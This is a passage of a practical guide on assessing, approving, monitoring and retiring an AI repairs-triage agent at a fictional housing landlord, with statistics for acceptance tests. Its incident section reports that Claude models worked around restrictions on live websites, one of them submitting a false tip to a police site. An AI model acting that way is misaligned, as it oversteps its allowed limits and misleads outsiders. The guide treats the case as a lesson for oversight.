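The landlord's vendor may pass questions about the underlying model to the company that trained it. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other institutions have scored such companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40 out of 100, well below the year before, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

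The fall in scores somewhat overstates the decline in disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers replaced some indicators, made others stricter and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Those two scored 14 each, among the lowest scores in the index's history. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that they disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. The researchers think disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, so a buyer can get more information by choosing a product built on a different developer's model.

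The index is a guide to companies' habits rather than to current models, because newer models have since replaced those it covers, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a company could be very open about serious faults. The index is most useful to a buyer for the reports behind the scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects all 13, seven written by the companies and six by the research team. A buyer can look up its model's developer and see which questions that developer has answered before, which makes it easier to tell when a vendor is wrong to claim that nobody could know the answer.

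*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 AI agents under six categories of information, including autonomy and control, evaluation, and safety. It covers widely used agents in depth, so it is unlikely to include a specialist product for landlords. If the vendor has built on one of the 30, that agent's entry is worth reading. Otherwise, the landlord can use the six categories to check for questions it has forgotten to ask.

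### Reading a performance claim

Suppose the vendor now says that its repairs agent is 97% accurate. On 40,000 requests a year, that means 1,200 mistakes, but the figure doesn't reveal how many of them are missed emergencies. All three of these invented agents are 97% accurate:

| | Emergencies missed, out of 400 | Routine requests marked urgent | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
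| Agent B | 20 | 1,180 | 1,200 |
| Agent C | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |

Agent C is worse than useless because it would send 800 emergency contractors to dripping taps and none to a gas leak. Yet all three agents would score lower than the one that marks every request as routine, which gets 99%.

To make sense of any performance claim, the landlord needs to know the metric, the dataset, the baseline and the version tested.

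The metric should be the miss rate, the share of real emergencies that the agent fails to mark as urgent. A vendor may instead give the share that the agent catches, called recall or sensitivity. The landlord also needs the number of false alarms at the same setting, because a vendor can reduce the miss rate to zero by having the agent mark everything as urgent. Agent B's 1,180 false alarms would mean about three unnecessary emergency visits a day, and the landlord has to decide whether it can afford them.

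A vendor's technical terms need checking too. One vendor in the FactSheet study reported "precision" of 79.5%, which it defined as correct answers that matched what the question asked for. In statistics, precision is the share of a system's positive results that are correct. Neither definition is wrong, but a buyer who compared that 79.5% with another vendor's precision might be comparing different measures.

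The mix of cases in a test dataset can greatly change a score. Many testers use equal numbers of emergencies and routine requests, because they would otherwise need 100,000 requests to get 1,000 emergencies. Agent B catches 95% of emergencies and wrongly marks about 3% of routine requests as urgent. In a test with 1,000 of each, it would raise 950 real alarms and 30 false ones, so 97% of its alarms would be real. At the landlord, it would raise 380 real alarms and 1,180 false ones, so only 24% would be real. The vendor could truthfully advertise 97% precision, but the repairs team might start to ignore the alarms because three out of four were false.

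The landlord should also ask where the messages came from, who decided which ones were emergencies, and whether the vendor used the same messages to improve the agent. If it did, the agent might do much worse on new messages. Messages that the vendor's staff made up are probably too easy, because someone inventing a message about a gas leak tends to mention gas.

A baseline is whatever the vendor compares the agent with. The landlord can compare it with its own staff and also with a simple rule. If a list of 30 words such as "gas", "smoke" and "flood" catches 90% of emergencies, an agent that catches 95% improves on the list by only five percentage points. A vendor that reports a 40% improvement may only be comparing the agent with its previous version.

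The version should include the model, the vendor's instructions to it and the setting that decides how urgent a request must be before the agent marks it as an emergency. Lowering that setting could turn Agent B into Agent A without any change to the model. The landlord needs to know that the vendor tested the setting it plans to supply.

When a vendor gives a full answer, the landlord can check part of it with little effort. If the vendor reports nine misses among 450 emergencies, the landlord can ask for the messages and run 50 of them again. These should include all nine misses, with the rest chosen at random, because the agent's errors are more informative than its correct answers. One or two different results could be chance, since a language model doesn't always give the same answer twice, but ten would suggest that the vendor had tested something other than the agent it is supplying.

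### Testing on the landlord's own past cases

Even a thorough and honest vendor test used other people's messages, so the landlord should run an acceptance test, which the agent must pass before the landlord accepts it. Unlike the vendor, the landlord has a year of real requests and a record of what contractors found when they arrived.

1. **List last year's emergencies.** Use what the contractor found, not the priority that staff gave the request. Search complaints and repeat visits as well, because an emergency that staff missed last year may be in the records as a routine job, and leaving it out would make the test too easy.
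2. **Keep some back.** Of the 400 or so, choose 300 at random for this test and save 100 for the next version. Once the vendor has seen which messages the agent missed, it can fix those particular ones, and they no longer make a fair test.
3. **Remove the answers.** Take out priority codes, contractors' notes and later replies, leaving only what the tenant had sent by the time staff first read the request.
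4. **Fix the version and the pass mark.** Write both down before the test starts, and keep booking switched off.
5. **Add routine requests.** A random 1,000 is enough for a rough estimate of false alarms. If the agent marked 30 of them as urgent, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 4%, or about 800 to 1,600 false alarms a year.
6. **Run the test, count the misses and read every one.** Five unrelated misses may be bad luck. Five misses that all involve photos without text point to a fault that someone can fix.

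Tenants' messages contain personal data, so the landlord needs data protection advice before it runs them through the vendor's system. It should also find out whether the agent judges each request separately or ranks it against the others in the queue. If the agent ranks them, a test pile with 300 emergencies would not resemble a normal day's queue, and the landlord would have to replay whole days of requests in order.

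### How many emergencies are enough

Suppose the agent catches all 300. Its miss rate could still be above zero, because an agent that misses very few emergencies might get through 300 without missing any. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* emergencies is:

chance of no misses = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the miss rate were 1%, the chance of no misses in 300 emergencies would be 0.99^300, or just under 5%. A higher miss rate would make a clean result even less likely. The landlord can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. On 400 emergencies a year, that still allows up to four misses before staff check the routine queue. When a test finds no misses, dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit, in this case 3/300, or 1%.

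The table shows the same upper limit for other results.

| Emergencies tested | Missed in the test | Upper limit on the miss rate | Misses that would allow in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 23 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 12 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 10 |
| 300 | 8 | 4.8% | 19 |
| 300 | 15 | 7.6% | 30 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0.25% | 1 |

To show that the agent misses no more than one emergency a year, the landlord would need to test it on 1,200 emergencies, which is three years' worth, and find no misses. The landlord could use older records, but tenants may have worded their requests differently before it changed its request form.

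The pass mark depends on how many of the agent's misses staff would catch. Suppose the Director of Housing will accept no more than two missed emergencies a year after the staff check. If staff catch 90% of the agent's misses, the agent can miss 20 emergencies a year, or 5%. It would then pass with eight or fewer misses in 300, because the upper limit on its miss rate would be below 5%. But if staff catch only half, the agent can miss no more than four a year, or 1%, and even one miss in 300 is too many. So the landlord should measure what share of misses staff catch before it sets the pass mark.

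A very strict pass mark will also reject good agents. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.5% would miss about two emergencies a year, but would have a 78% chance of missing at least one in a test of 300. If the pass mark allowed up to eight misses, an agent that misses 2% would pass about 85% of the time. If the landlord needs the strict mark but doesn't want to reject a good agent by accident, it has to test more emergencies. Repeating the test until the agent passes would eventually let a bad agent through.

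The calculation also assumes that the 300 emergencies are independent of each other and resemble next year's. If 30 of the messages came from one block of flats on the night a pipe burst, they are closer to one case than to 30. An overall result can also hide a weakness in a small group. If 40 of the 300 were gas leaks and the agent caught them all, its miss rate for gas leaks could still be as high as about 7%. If 12 were in Polish and it caught all of those, its miss rate for Polish messages could be as high as about 22%.

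The landlord can't collect more real gas leak reports just for a test, but its staff can rewrite the 40 it has to match the causes listed in the safety note, for example by removing the word "gas". The rewritten reports are good for finding faults, but they shouldn't count towards the miss rate because nobody knows how often tenants write like that.

### What a test can't fill in

An acceptance test can make up for a lot of missing disclosure. If the vendor won't describe its training data, the landlord can still measure whether the agent does worse on messages from tenants who write in poor English, which is probably what it most wanted to know. If the vendor won't explain how the agent handles a failed connection, the landlord can have someone disconnect the booking software during the test and watch what the agent does.

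But testing doesn't reveal who else receives tenants' messages, when the developer plans to withdraw the model, or what went wrong at another landlord. Asking the agent which model it runs on isn't reliable either, because a language model may give a wrong answer about itself. The landlord needs a written statement of these facts from the vendor and, where possible, a second source such as an existing customer. Until it has a statement, it should leave the entry as "unknown" in the register and treat the gap as a hazard in the safety note. For example, if the landlord doesn't know whether the vendor can change the model without notice, it could rerun 50 of the test messages every week.

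### When to bring in an independent tester

The landlord's own staff can run most of the acceptance test, because they understand repairs and the arithmetic is simple. An outside tester is worth paying for in four situations:

- **The test needs skills the landlord doesn't have.** Someone who tries to manipulate the agent through tenants' messages has to know how such attacks work, and a housing officer's failure to break the agent is weak evidence that an attacker would fail.
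- **The vendor will show its evidence only to a third party.** This is the compromise for a vendor whose test data is valuable.
- **Everyone inside wants the agent to pass.** If the head of repairs has promised savings from January, someone else should decide whether a doubtful case was really an emergency.
- **The vendor disputes a bad result.** A tester whom both sides accept can rerun the disputed cases.

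The landlord should put the same four questions to the tester as to the vendor. A report that describes the agent as "robust" without giving the dataset, metric, baseline and version is no better than a FactSheet. The landlord should choose and pay the tester itself, and the contract should let the landlord see the raw results even if the vendor dislikes them. Several landlords with the same product could share the cost of the attack tests, which depend mostly on the product. Each would still have to test the agent on its own past emergencies.

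### When to walk away

A missing answer is not always a reason to reject a product. A vendor that has never counted missed emergencies but lets the landlord test its agent on 300 of them is a better prospect than one that has an impressive brochure but doesn't allow testing. The landlord can accept quite large gaps for a low-tier tool, because little harm would follow if the vendor were wrong.

For a high-tier system like the repairs agent, the landlord should be ready to end the purchase if:

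- the vendor provides no count of missed emergencies and won't allow a test on past cases either
- the vendor won't say which version it is supplying, or insists on changing it without notice
- the agent fails the acceptance test, and neither a different setting nor a staff check that the landlord can afford would bring the misses down far enough
- the landlord finds that the vendor gave a false answer about something it must have known

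The last of these is the most serious, because the landlord has to take the vendor's word for everything it can't test. Honest mistakes that the vendor corrects as soon as it notices them are different. If the landlord punished those, the vendor would soon stop reporting them.

The landlord can walk away more easily if it has prepared an alternative. It could keep ranking requests by hand, buy a different agent, or use a longer version of the fixed rule in the safety note, which needs no AI. It should test the rule on the same 300 emergencies as the agent. If the rule misses 12 and the agent misses 10, the difference is quite likely due to chance, and the landlord would have a good reason not to buy the agent.

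## Deciding whether to deploy and keeping the records current

If the fictional landlord finds no reason to reject the repairs agent, someone still has to decide whether to deploy it. That person needs all three records together.

The reviewer should first check that the register entry, safety note and vendor disclosure all describe the same system. The vendor may have tested a version from September, and the safety note may date from when the agent's booking function was switched off. Each document could be accurate without describing the agent that staff are about to use. The decision form should therefore start with the agent's exact version, settings and permissions, and the reviewer should compare each record with them.

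| Decision | When to choose it | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence covers the whole use, and the remaining risk is acceptable | Version, signature and next review date |
| Approve with limits | The evidence covers only part of the use | The limits, what enforces them, and when the approval runs out |
| Hold | Important evidence is missing, but someone could get it | What is missing, who will get it, and by when |
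| Refuse | The risk is too high, or nobody can get evidence that the use needs | The reasons, so that another team doesn't buy the same product next year |

A decision to hold deployment needs a date and a name as much as an approval does. Without them, the team that wanted the system may start using it "just as a trial".

### What the reviewer asks

For a high-tier system, the reviewer should be someone outside the project. These seven questions cover most of what that person needs to know:

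1. Do the records match the version and settings that staff will use?
2. If the agent makes its worst realistic mistake, what stops the mistake from hurting someone?
3. Has anyone watched each control work, on a busy night as well as a quiet morning?
4. How does the remaining risk compare with what happens now, without the agent?
5. Which people, messages or hours does the evidence leave out?
6. What has the vendor refused to disclose, and could the answer change the decision?
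7. Who will notice if the agent gets worse, and who can switch it off tonight?

Many organisations assess the AI model but not the tools, data and systems it works with. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) examines reports from 31 organisations under the Hiroshima AI Process, an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Of the 26 that build or deploy agents, 20 described specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight described assessments that also covered the agent's tools, data, connected systems and workflows, though some of the others may do this without reporting it. Small organisations can make such checks too. One that examines what each tool can reach, and what it could do without a person, is a micro-enterprise.

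### What missing evidence should do to the decision

A gap in the evidence should count for more in a higher tier. If nobody knows which model runs a tool that tidies up meeting notes, the owner can write "unknown" in the register and keep using the tool. For the repairs agent, the same gap means that nobody can match the test results to the system, so the decision should be to hold.

A system in any tier should not go ahead if it has no owner or no way to switch it off.

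Sometimes the landlord can change the use so that the missing evidence no longer matters. If the acceptance test included only 12 messages in Polish, the landlord could send every Polish message straight to a person instead of spending a year collecting more. If nobody has tested the agent at night, staff can rank requests by hand at night. This is usually the best reason to approve with limits, but the limit has to address the gap. Restricting the agent to one estate doesn't make up for the shortage of Polish test messages, because tenants on that estate may write in Polish too.

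Good evidence on one point can't make up for missing evidence on another. If a reviewer adds up scores across the three records, a thorough security certificate can offset an untested staff check, and the reviewer can end up approving a dangerous system.

### Who may sign, stop and restart

The person who accepts the risk in the safety note should also sign the decision. Stopping and restarting need different rules.

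| Tier | Who may approve | Who may stop it | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | System owner | Any user can stop using it; the owner can withdraw it | System owner |
| Medium | The owner's manager | The owner or whoever is on duty | The owner's manager |
| High | A senior manager, after an outside review | Whoever is on duty, without asking anyone | The senior manager who approved it, or a named deputy |

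It should be easier to stop a system than to restart it. If a duty officer disables the repairs agent because of a false alarm, staff have to rank requests by hand for a few hours. If the head of repairs restarts it too early, a tenant could wait all night with a gas leak. The named deputy is important because if only one person can give approval, they tend to email permission while away and sign later.

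British financial firms have a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for parts of the business. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) advises those firms to assign responsibility for approving uses of AI, managing model and data risk, overseeing AI services from other companies, and keeping operations running when something fails. A council could copy this list. Overseeing other companies' services is the easiest responsibility to forget, because the procurement team may think its job ended when the vendor signed the contract.

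### The repairs agent gets a limited approval

Suppose the landlord finishes its tests in January 2027, by which time the vendor has named the model and its version. The results here are invented. Together, the agent and the fixed rule for gas and smells miss four of the 300 past emergencies, which is within the pass mark of eight. Staff on the day shift catch 18 of 20 old emergencies that the landlord reworded and added to the routine queue, but nobody has tested the night shift.

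The Director of Housing will accept no more than two missed emergencies a year. The best estimate is well below that:

400 × 4/300 × 2/20 = about 0.5 a year

But both tests were small. The true miss rate of the agent and the rule could be as high as 3%, which would be 12 emergencies a year, and staff could be missing as many as 28% of those. The cautious estimate is:

12 × 0.28 = about 3.4 a year

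(This is more pessimistic than either test alone would justify, since both results would have to be misleading in the same direction.) The evidence is good enough to try the agent but not to use it everywhere, so the Director approves it with limits until 30 April:

- The agent ranks requests only during the day. Staff rank by hand at night.
- A person approves every booking before the agent makes it.
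- Messages that aren't in English, or that contain only a photo, go straight to a person.
- Staff plant 80 more old emergencies in the routine queue, half of them at night on a copy of the queue that nobody relies on.

If half of all emergencies arrive by day, the cautious estimate falls to 1.7 a year. The estimate falls only because fewer tenants depend on the agent. A tenant who reports a leak at noon faces the same risk as before, so the landlord should treat the daytime limit as a way to gain time for testing. If staff miss no more than five of the next 80 planted emergencies, and the night shift does about as well as the day shift, the cautious estimate for the whole service will be about 1.6 a year. The Director could then lift the night restriction.

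### Changes that reopen the decision

An approval covers the system as it was on the day of the decision. A change trigger is an event that makes some of the earlier evidence invalid until somebody reviews it. Repeating the whole assessment after each change would take so much work that staff would stop reporting changes, so it helps to decide in advance which evidence needs review after each trigger.

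| Change | What it reopens | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, instructions, filters or urgency setting | Acceptance test, remaining risk, the vendor's test results | Permissions, spending limits, the way to switch it off |
| New data source, such as each tenant's repair history | Privacy review, hazards, acceptance test (the agent might mark down people who complain often) | Contract terms, if they already cover the data |
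| New permission, such as closing requests | Hazards, risk tier, attack tests, sign-off | The ranking test, if ranking works as before |
| New user group, such as sheltered housing | Severity of each hazard, and a test on that group's messages | The vendor's information about the model |
| Incident or near miss | The hazard and controls involved, and the risk acceptance | Evidence about unrelated hazards |
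| Changed vendor terms | Data use, notice rights, permitted uses, liability | Test results, if the product is the same |
| A weaker control, such as one night worker instead of two | Remaining risk and sign-off | The agent's own test results |

The last row is easy to miss because nothing in the software changes. A manager who rewrites the rota may not know that the safety note relies on two people being on duty.

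The register's keeper won't hear about most of these changes unless asking about them is part of someone's normal work. IT can add "does this affect an AI system?" to its form for access requests, procurement can ask it at each renewal, and whoever plans the rota can have a list of the shifts that the controls on AI systems depend on. The software that logs the model version should alert the owner when the version changes. Approvals should expire after a fixed period, in case everyone misses a change.

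### A vendor's model swap

A contract may promise 30 days' notice of a new model, but the landlord may still get only one day, so it needs a quick check that can find a disastrous failure within an hour. It could keep 50 past emergency messages that the current version catches, run them through the new version, and suspend the agent if the new version misses three or more. The check would catch the problem about nine times in ten if the new version missed 10% of such messages, but only about a third of the time if it missed 4%. A clean result therefore isn't enough to justify switching the new version on for a high-tier use.

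Here is how a swap might go for the landlord, again with invented details.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the landlord does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | The vendor announces that it will move all customers to a "better" model the next day | The duty officer disables the agent's login, and staff rank by hand |
| 9 March | The new version misses four of the 50 quick-check messages | The owner updates the register and tells the vendor |
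| 10–12 March | The landlord repeats the acceptance test on 140 emergencies it has not used before | The new version misses nine; the pass mark is two |
| 15 March | The vendor restores the old version for this landlord until 30 June | Staff run the quick check and compare every setting |
| 16 March | The old version passes | The Director restarts the agent, with the same limits |

The 140 emergencies are the 100 that the landlord held back in January and 40 that have arrived since. The pass mark is two misses because, with any more, the landlord couldn't be confident that the true rate was below 5%. The landlord also runs the old version on the same messages, and it misses two, so the messages weren't unusually hard. In seven of the nine misses, the tenant mentioned the emergency near the end of a long message, which gives the vendor something specific to fix.

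A rollback is also a change. The vendor might restore the old model but leave the new instructions in place, creating a combination that nobody has tested. Staff therefore compare the settings before anyone restarts the agent.

The landlord has also used up its spare emergencies, because the vendor has now seen the ones its new model missed. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, the landlord needs at least 59 new emergencies with no misses, which take about eight weeks to arrive at 400 a year. By mid-June it will have about 100, enough for a test that allows one miss. If the vendor changed its model every month, the landlord could never collect enough new cases of its own to test each version. It would have to use older records, share test messages with other landlords, or limit the agent to work where a miss does less harm.

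### Agent reliability profiles

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the approved limits, the evidence and the change triggers into one standard document. The paper is a working draft that is dated September and appeared in October. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks, and three of the six authors work for MLCommons, the non-profit that sponsors the proposal.

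The need is perhaps greatest in the United States, where in April 2026 the federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their model risk guidance. Banks there have no shared way to describe what an agent may do.

Each profile covers one deployment, not a product. An agent used with a read-only login in a test environment and also with a live login would need two profiles. The central claim is that the agent works reliably inside an "operating boundary", which has four parts. The right-hand column shows how the landlord might fill them in for its limited approval.

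| Part of the boundary | What the draft offers | The repairs agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | Five tiers, from T0 (it only reads or suggests) to T4 (it acts without approval at the time, and software blocks anything outside its limits) | T2 for booking, because a person approves each one; at least T3 for ranking, because a rank takes effect before anyone checks it |
| Operational design domain | The use, data, people, place and cost of failure; 52 candidate uses in finance | Daytime repair requests in English from council tenants |
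| Action classes | Twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents, sorted into permitted and prohibited | May rank, propose bookings and text appointment times; may not pay, delete or close anything |
| Control envelope | 55 controls in six layers | The fixed rule, spending caps, staff check and a login that the duty officer can disable |

The tier depends on what people do, even if the agent's settings imply a different one. In T2 a person approves every important action. If the logs show that staff approve each booking in two seconds and never reject one, Hsu and colleagues would reclassify the agent as T3, where it handles the whole task and a person steps in only when it asks. To check for this, they suggest giving reviewers harmless but wrong proposals and blocking those proposals before they take effect. This is similar to the landlord's planted emergencies.

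A profile also has floors, which are minimum results the agent must reach. If the agent fails one, nobody can issue the profile, however good the agent's average is. For an agent that helps investigate financial crime, one floor in the draft is that it must not make up facts in a report. The landlord's pass mark works the same way.

The strength of the evidence is set out in three levels:

- **Level 1, Asserted:** the organisation compiles its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs. Nobody runs the agent.
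- **Level 2, Validated:** the organisation tests the agent in its own environment.
- **Level 3, Verified:** a qualified independent assessor runs those tests.

An agent can have a different level for each part of its boundary, and the lowest one becomes the headline:

headline level = min(autonomy, domain, actions, controls)

An independent check of the repairs agent's permissions would not raise the headline above Level 1 if nobody had tested its controls. A separate label covers agents that an assessor has run in a shared test environment. Results from that environment are comparable across organisations but less informative about how an agent behaves in its own workplace.

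Each profile lists the changes that normally void it: a new domain, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of an important control, new access, new ways for agents to delegate to each other, or a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour. Each profile also has an end date, which in the draft's two worked examples is one month away, or sooner if something important changes.

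A one-month validity period would suit the landlord poorly, because it gets only about 33 emergencies a month. Even if the agent caught them all, the true miss rate could be nearly 9%. A short validity period suits agents that handle thousands of checkable cases a week. Where the important cases are rare, a monthly renewal could confirm that the version, permissions and controls haven't changed, but it would add little evidence about misses.

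For firms where staff build their own agents, Hsu and colleagues propose a profile for the shared platform, setting a ceiling on what any agent built there can do. The draft cites BNY, an American bank, which reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. The profiles of individual agents would rely on the platform's profile, which saves a lot of work but means that a fault in it would void all of them at once.

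Nobody has yet tested whether any of this works. The draft contains no pilots and says that "the next step is empirical". Its support comes from related fields, including how regulators define where an automated car may drive and research showing that people who supervise a competent machine become slow and inattentive. This evidence makes the individual ideas plausible, but it doesn't show that two banks would describe the same agent in the same way, which is the first thing the team plans to test. The team would also stop if Level 1 profiles proved expensive to produce or of no use in decisions. It is still unresolved which changes need a complete retest and which need only a partial one, so the table of triggers above also rests on judgement.

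An organisation can improve its safety notes now, with almost no effort, by adopting the list of prohibited actions, the lowest-level rule and the end date. A "Level 2" label from a vendor would be much less useful, because the profile is also supposed to describe the buyer's own settings and staff.

### What the FCA published for British firms

The FCA has given British financial firms examples of good and poor practice rather than such a template. FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, draws these examples from the regulator's supervision, its contact with industry and its test programmes for AI. They cover the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The FCA considers existing rules sufficient and intends the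 examples to help firms apply them.

*Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) lists weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring as problems. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the regulator's concern about dependence on suppliers. The FCA had already encountered this problem in 2025, when it spoke to about 140 firms. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), the FCA described checking a supplier's use of AI against a firm's own risk framework as a "challenge".

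Lawyers disagree about how much the examples help. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in its article on LawFuel, expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and be ready to show evidence. To do that, a firm needs a list of its uses. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports warnings from lawyers that enforcement may follow, after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Both views can be right, because a firm may have to justify its decisions to a supervisor who has never said exactly what would be good enough. A dated record of its reasoning is then its best protection.

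The FCA published separate expectations for agents in late November. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

None of this binds a council, but the three areas are a useful check on the landlord's decision. For example, the acceptance test treats every emergency alike, although losing the heating is far more dangerous for an 85-year-old tenant than for a 25-year-old. The safety note should deal with that difference.

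### When something goes wrong

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, along with events that caused harm. The landlord should use the same definition, because near misses are more common and staff can learn from them without anyone getting hurt.

Suppose a tenant phones to say that she reported a strange smell on Tuesday and nobody has come. The person who answers sends help first. After that, the records should lead from her complaint to the people who can fix the fault:

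1. **From the request to the log.** Her address or request number brings up her original message, the rank it got, the model version and any change that staff made.
2. **From the log to the register.** The login that set the rank belongs to system 014, the repairs agent.
3. **From the register to the owner.** The entry has the mobile number of the head of repairs and the steps for stopping the agent. The duty officer checks the safety note's stop conditions and disables the login if the event meets one.
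4. **From the register to the vendor.** The contract sets how quickly the vendor must respond and what it must hand over. Staff save the logs before the vendor changes anything.
5. **From the model field to other systems.** If another system uses the same model, its owner gets a call too.

The landlord can rehearse this with an invented complaint. If the person who takes the call doesn't know that an AI ranked the request, the process fails at the first step.

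Complaints alone won't reveal every problem. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during the company's tests and internal work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

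In one of those cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Most deployers would find the same search harder than Anthropic did. Anthropic had trained the model and was running it, so it didn't have to wait for a vendor's answer or ask a customer for logs.

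Someone who receives a false message may delete it, and may be unable to tell that an AI sent it. An organisation whose agent can contact outsiders therefore has to look for mistakes itself. Each week, the landlord could list everything the agent sent or booked, have software flag any recipient who isn't a tenant or an approved contractor, and read a random sample of the rest. Each text should also include a notice that an automated system sent it and a phone number for reporting mistakes.

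Reports from different people are useful even when one group supplies most of them. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that US aviation reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Contractors may be the landlord's best extra source, since they see what the fault was. The landlord could ask them to report any "routine" job that turned out to be an emergency.

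People report less if they expect punishment. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems combine learning with holding people to account, because the two goals require different designs. A reviewer who admits to having skimmed past a gas leak gives the landlord the information it needs to correct its estimate of how reliable the staff check is. If that admission leads to a disciplinary hearing, reviewers will probably stop making such admissions. Near-miss reports should go to someone other than the reviewer's line manager, and serious misconduct should have a separate process.

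### What the EU will require of deployers

The EU AI Act will make some of this compulsory for organisations that use high-risk systems. Under Article 26, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system, and pass relevant information to the provider
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months

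If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The provider must separately report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them, or within 10 days if someone has died.

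The EU has postponed these duties until at least December 2027. They are also narrower than good practice. A "serious incident" involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so a gas leak that a reviewer found in time would not count. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, because a tenant may not complain until the following winter. The landlord should keep its logs for as long as someone could reasonably challenge a decision, if data protection law allows it.

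### Retiring a system

A system can keep working after the organisation thinks it has retired it. The landlord might stop paying for the repairs agent and tell staff to use something else, while its login still works and a forgotten connection still sends tenants' messages to the vendor. The owner should:

- disable the agent's login, its access keys and the vendor's own access
- reassign or cancel unfinished bookings
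- export the logs, then get written proof that the vendor and its suppliers have deleted the data
- check whether any other system used the agent's output
- mark the register entry as retired, and keep the safety note and test results with it

A month later, someone should check that the login has shown no activity and the vendor has sent no new bill.

Before the last day, the landlord also has to make sure that people can rank requests by hand. If the agent has ranked them for three years, many of the staff who used to do it will have left. The landlord's emergency fallback has the same problem, so it is sensible to have staff rank by hand for one day every few months while the agent is still running.

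### Checking readiness for advanced assurance

An organisation can test whether its records are good enough by requesting them as an outside auditor or tester would. Someone other than the owner picks one high-tier system in the morning and asks for its records. By the end of the day, that person should have everything in this table.

| Item | What an assessor can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Register entry, with the permissions that the software really allows | Set the scope, or see what the agent could damage |
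| Exact version, instructions and settings, today and on the date of each test | Tell which results still apply |
| Safety note and signed decision, with limits and end date | Know what claim to check |
| Proof that each control works, such as planted-emergency results | Judge the remaining risk |
| Vendor file, including refusals and the dates of unanswered questions | Separate evidence from promises |
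| Acceptance test: messages, correct answers, results and the pass mark set beforehand | Repeat the test |
| Complete log of any one request the assessor chooses | Reconstruct a mistake |
| Incidents, near misses and changes since the last test | See what the earlier tests missed |
| A test copy that can't book real contractors, and the vendor's written permission to attack it | Start adversarial testing safely and legally |
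| Names of the duty officer and others who use the system, with time to talk | Find out whether staff work as the documents describe |

The assessor may have to view tenants' messages on site instead of receiving a copy, and that still counts. Running the exercise while the owner is on holiday helps, because a record that only one person can find is likely to be unavailable in an emergency.

Better filing solves the problem when a document takes three days to find, but if the document doesn't exist, the system may have to go back on hold. Hsu and colleagues take a similar view of agents in complicated computer systems. They recommend close scrutiny of an agent, whatever its claimed autonomy tier, if the organisation can't list every tool the agent can use.

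The invented landlord would probably do quite well after its difficult March, because it has the January and March test results, the signed limits and a log of every request. But if the log records the model's name and not the vendor's instructions to it, an outside tester could see that the agent ranked a burst pipe as routine in February but could not recreate the version that did it. The landlord would need to ask the vendor for a dated copy of the instructions, and to have each later change added to the log, before paying anyone for an advanced test.
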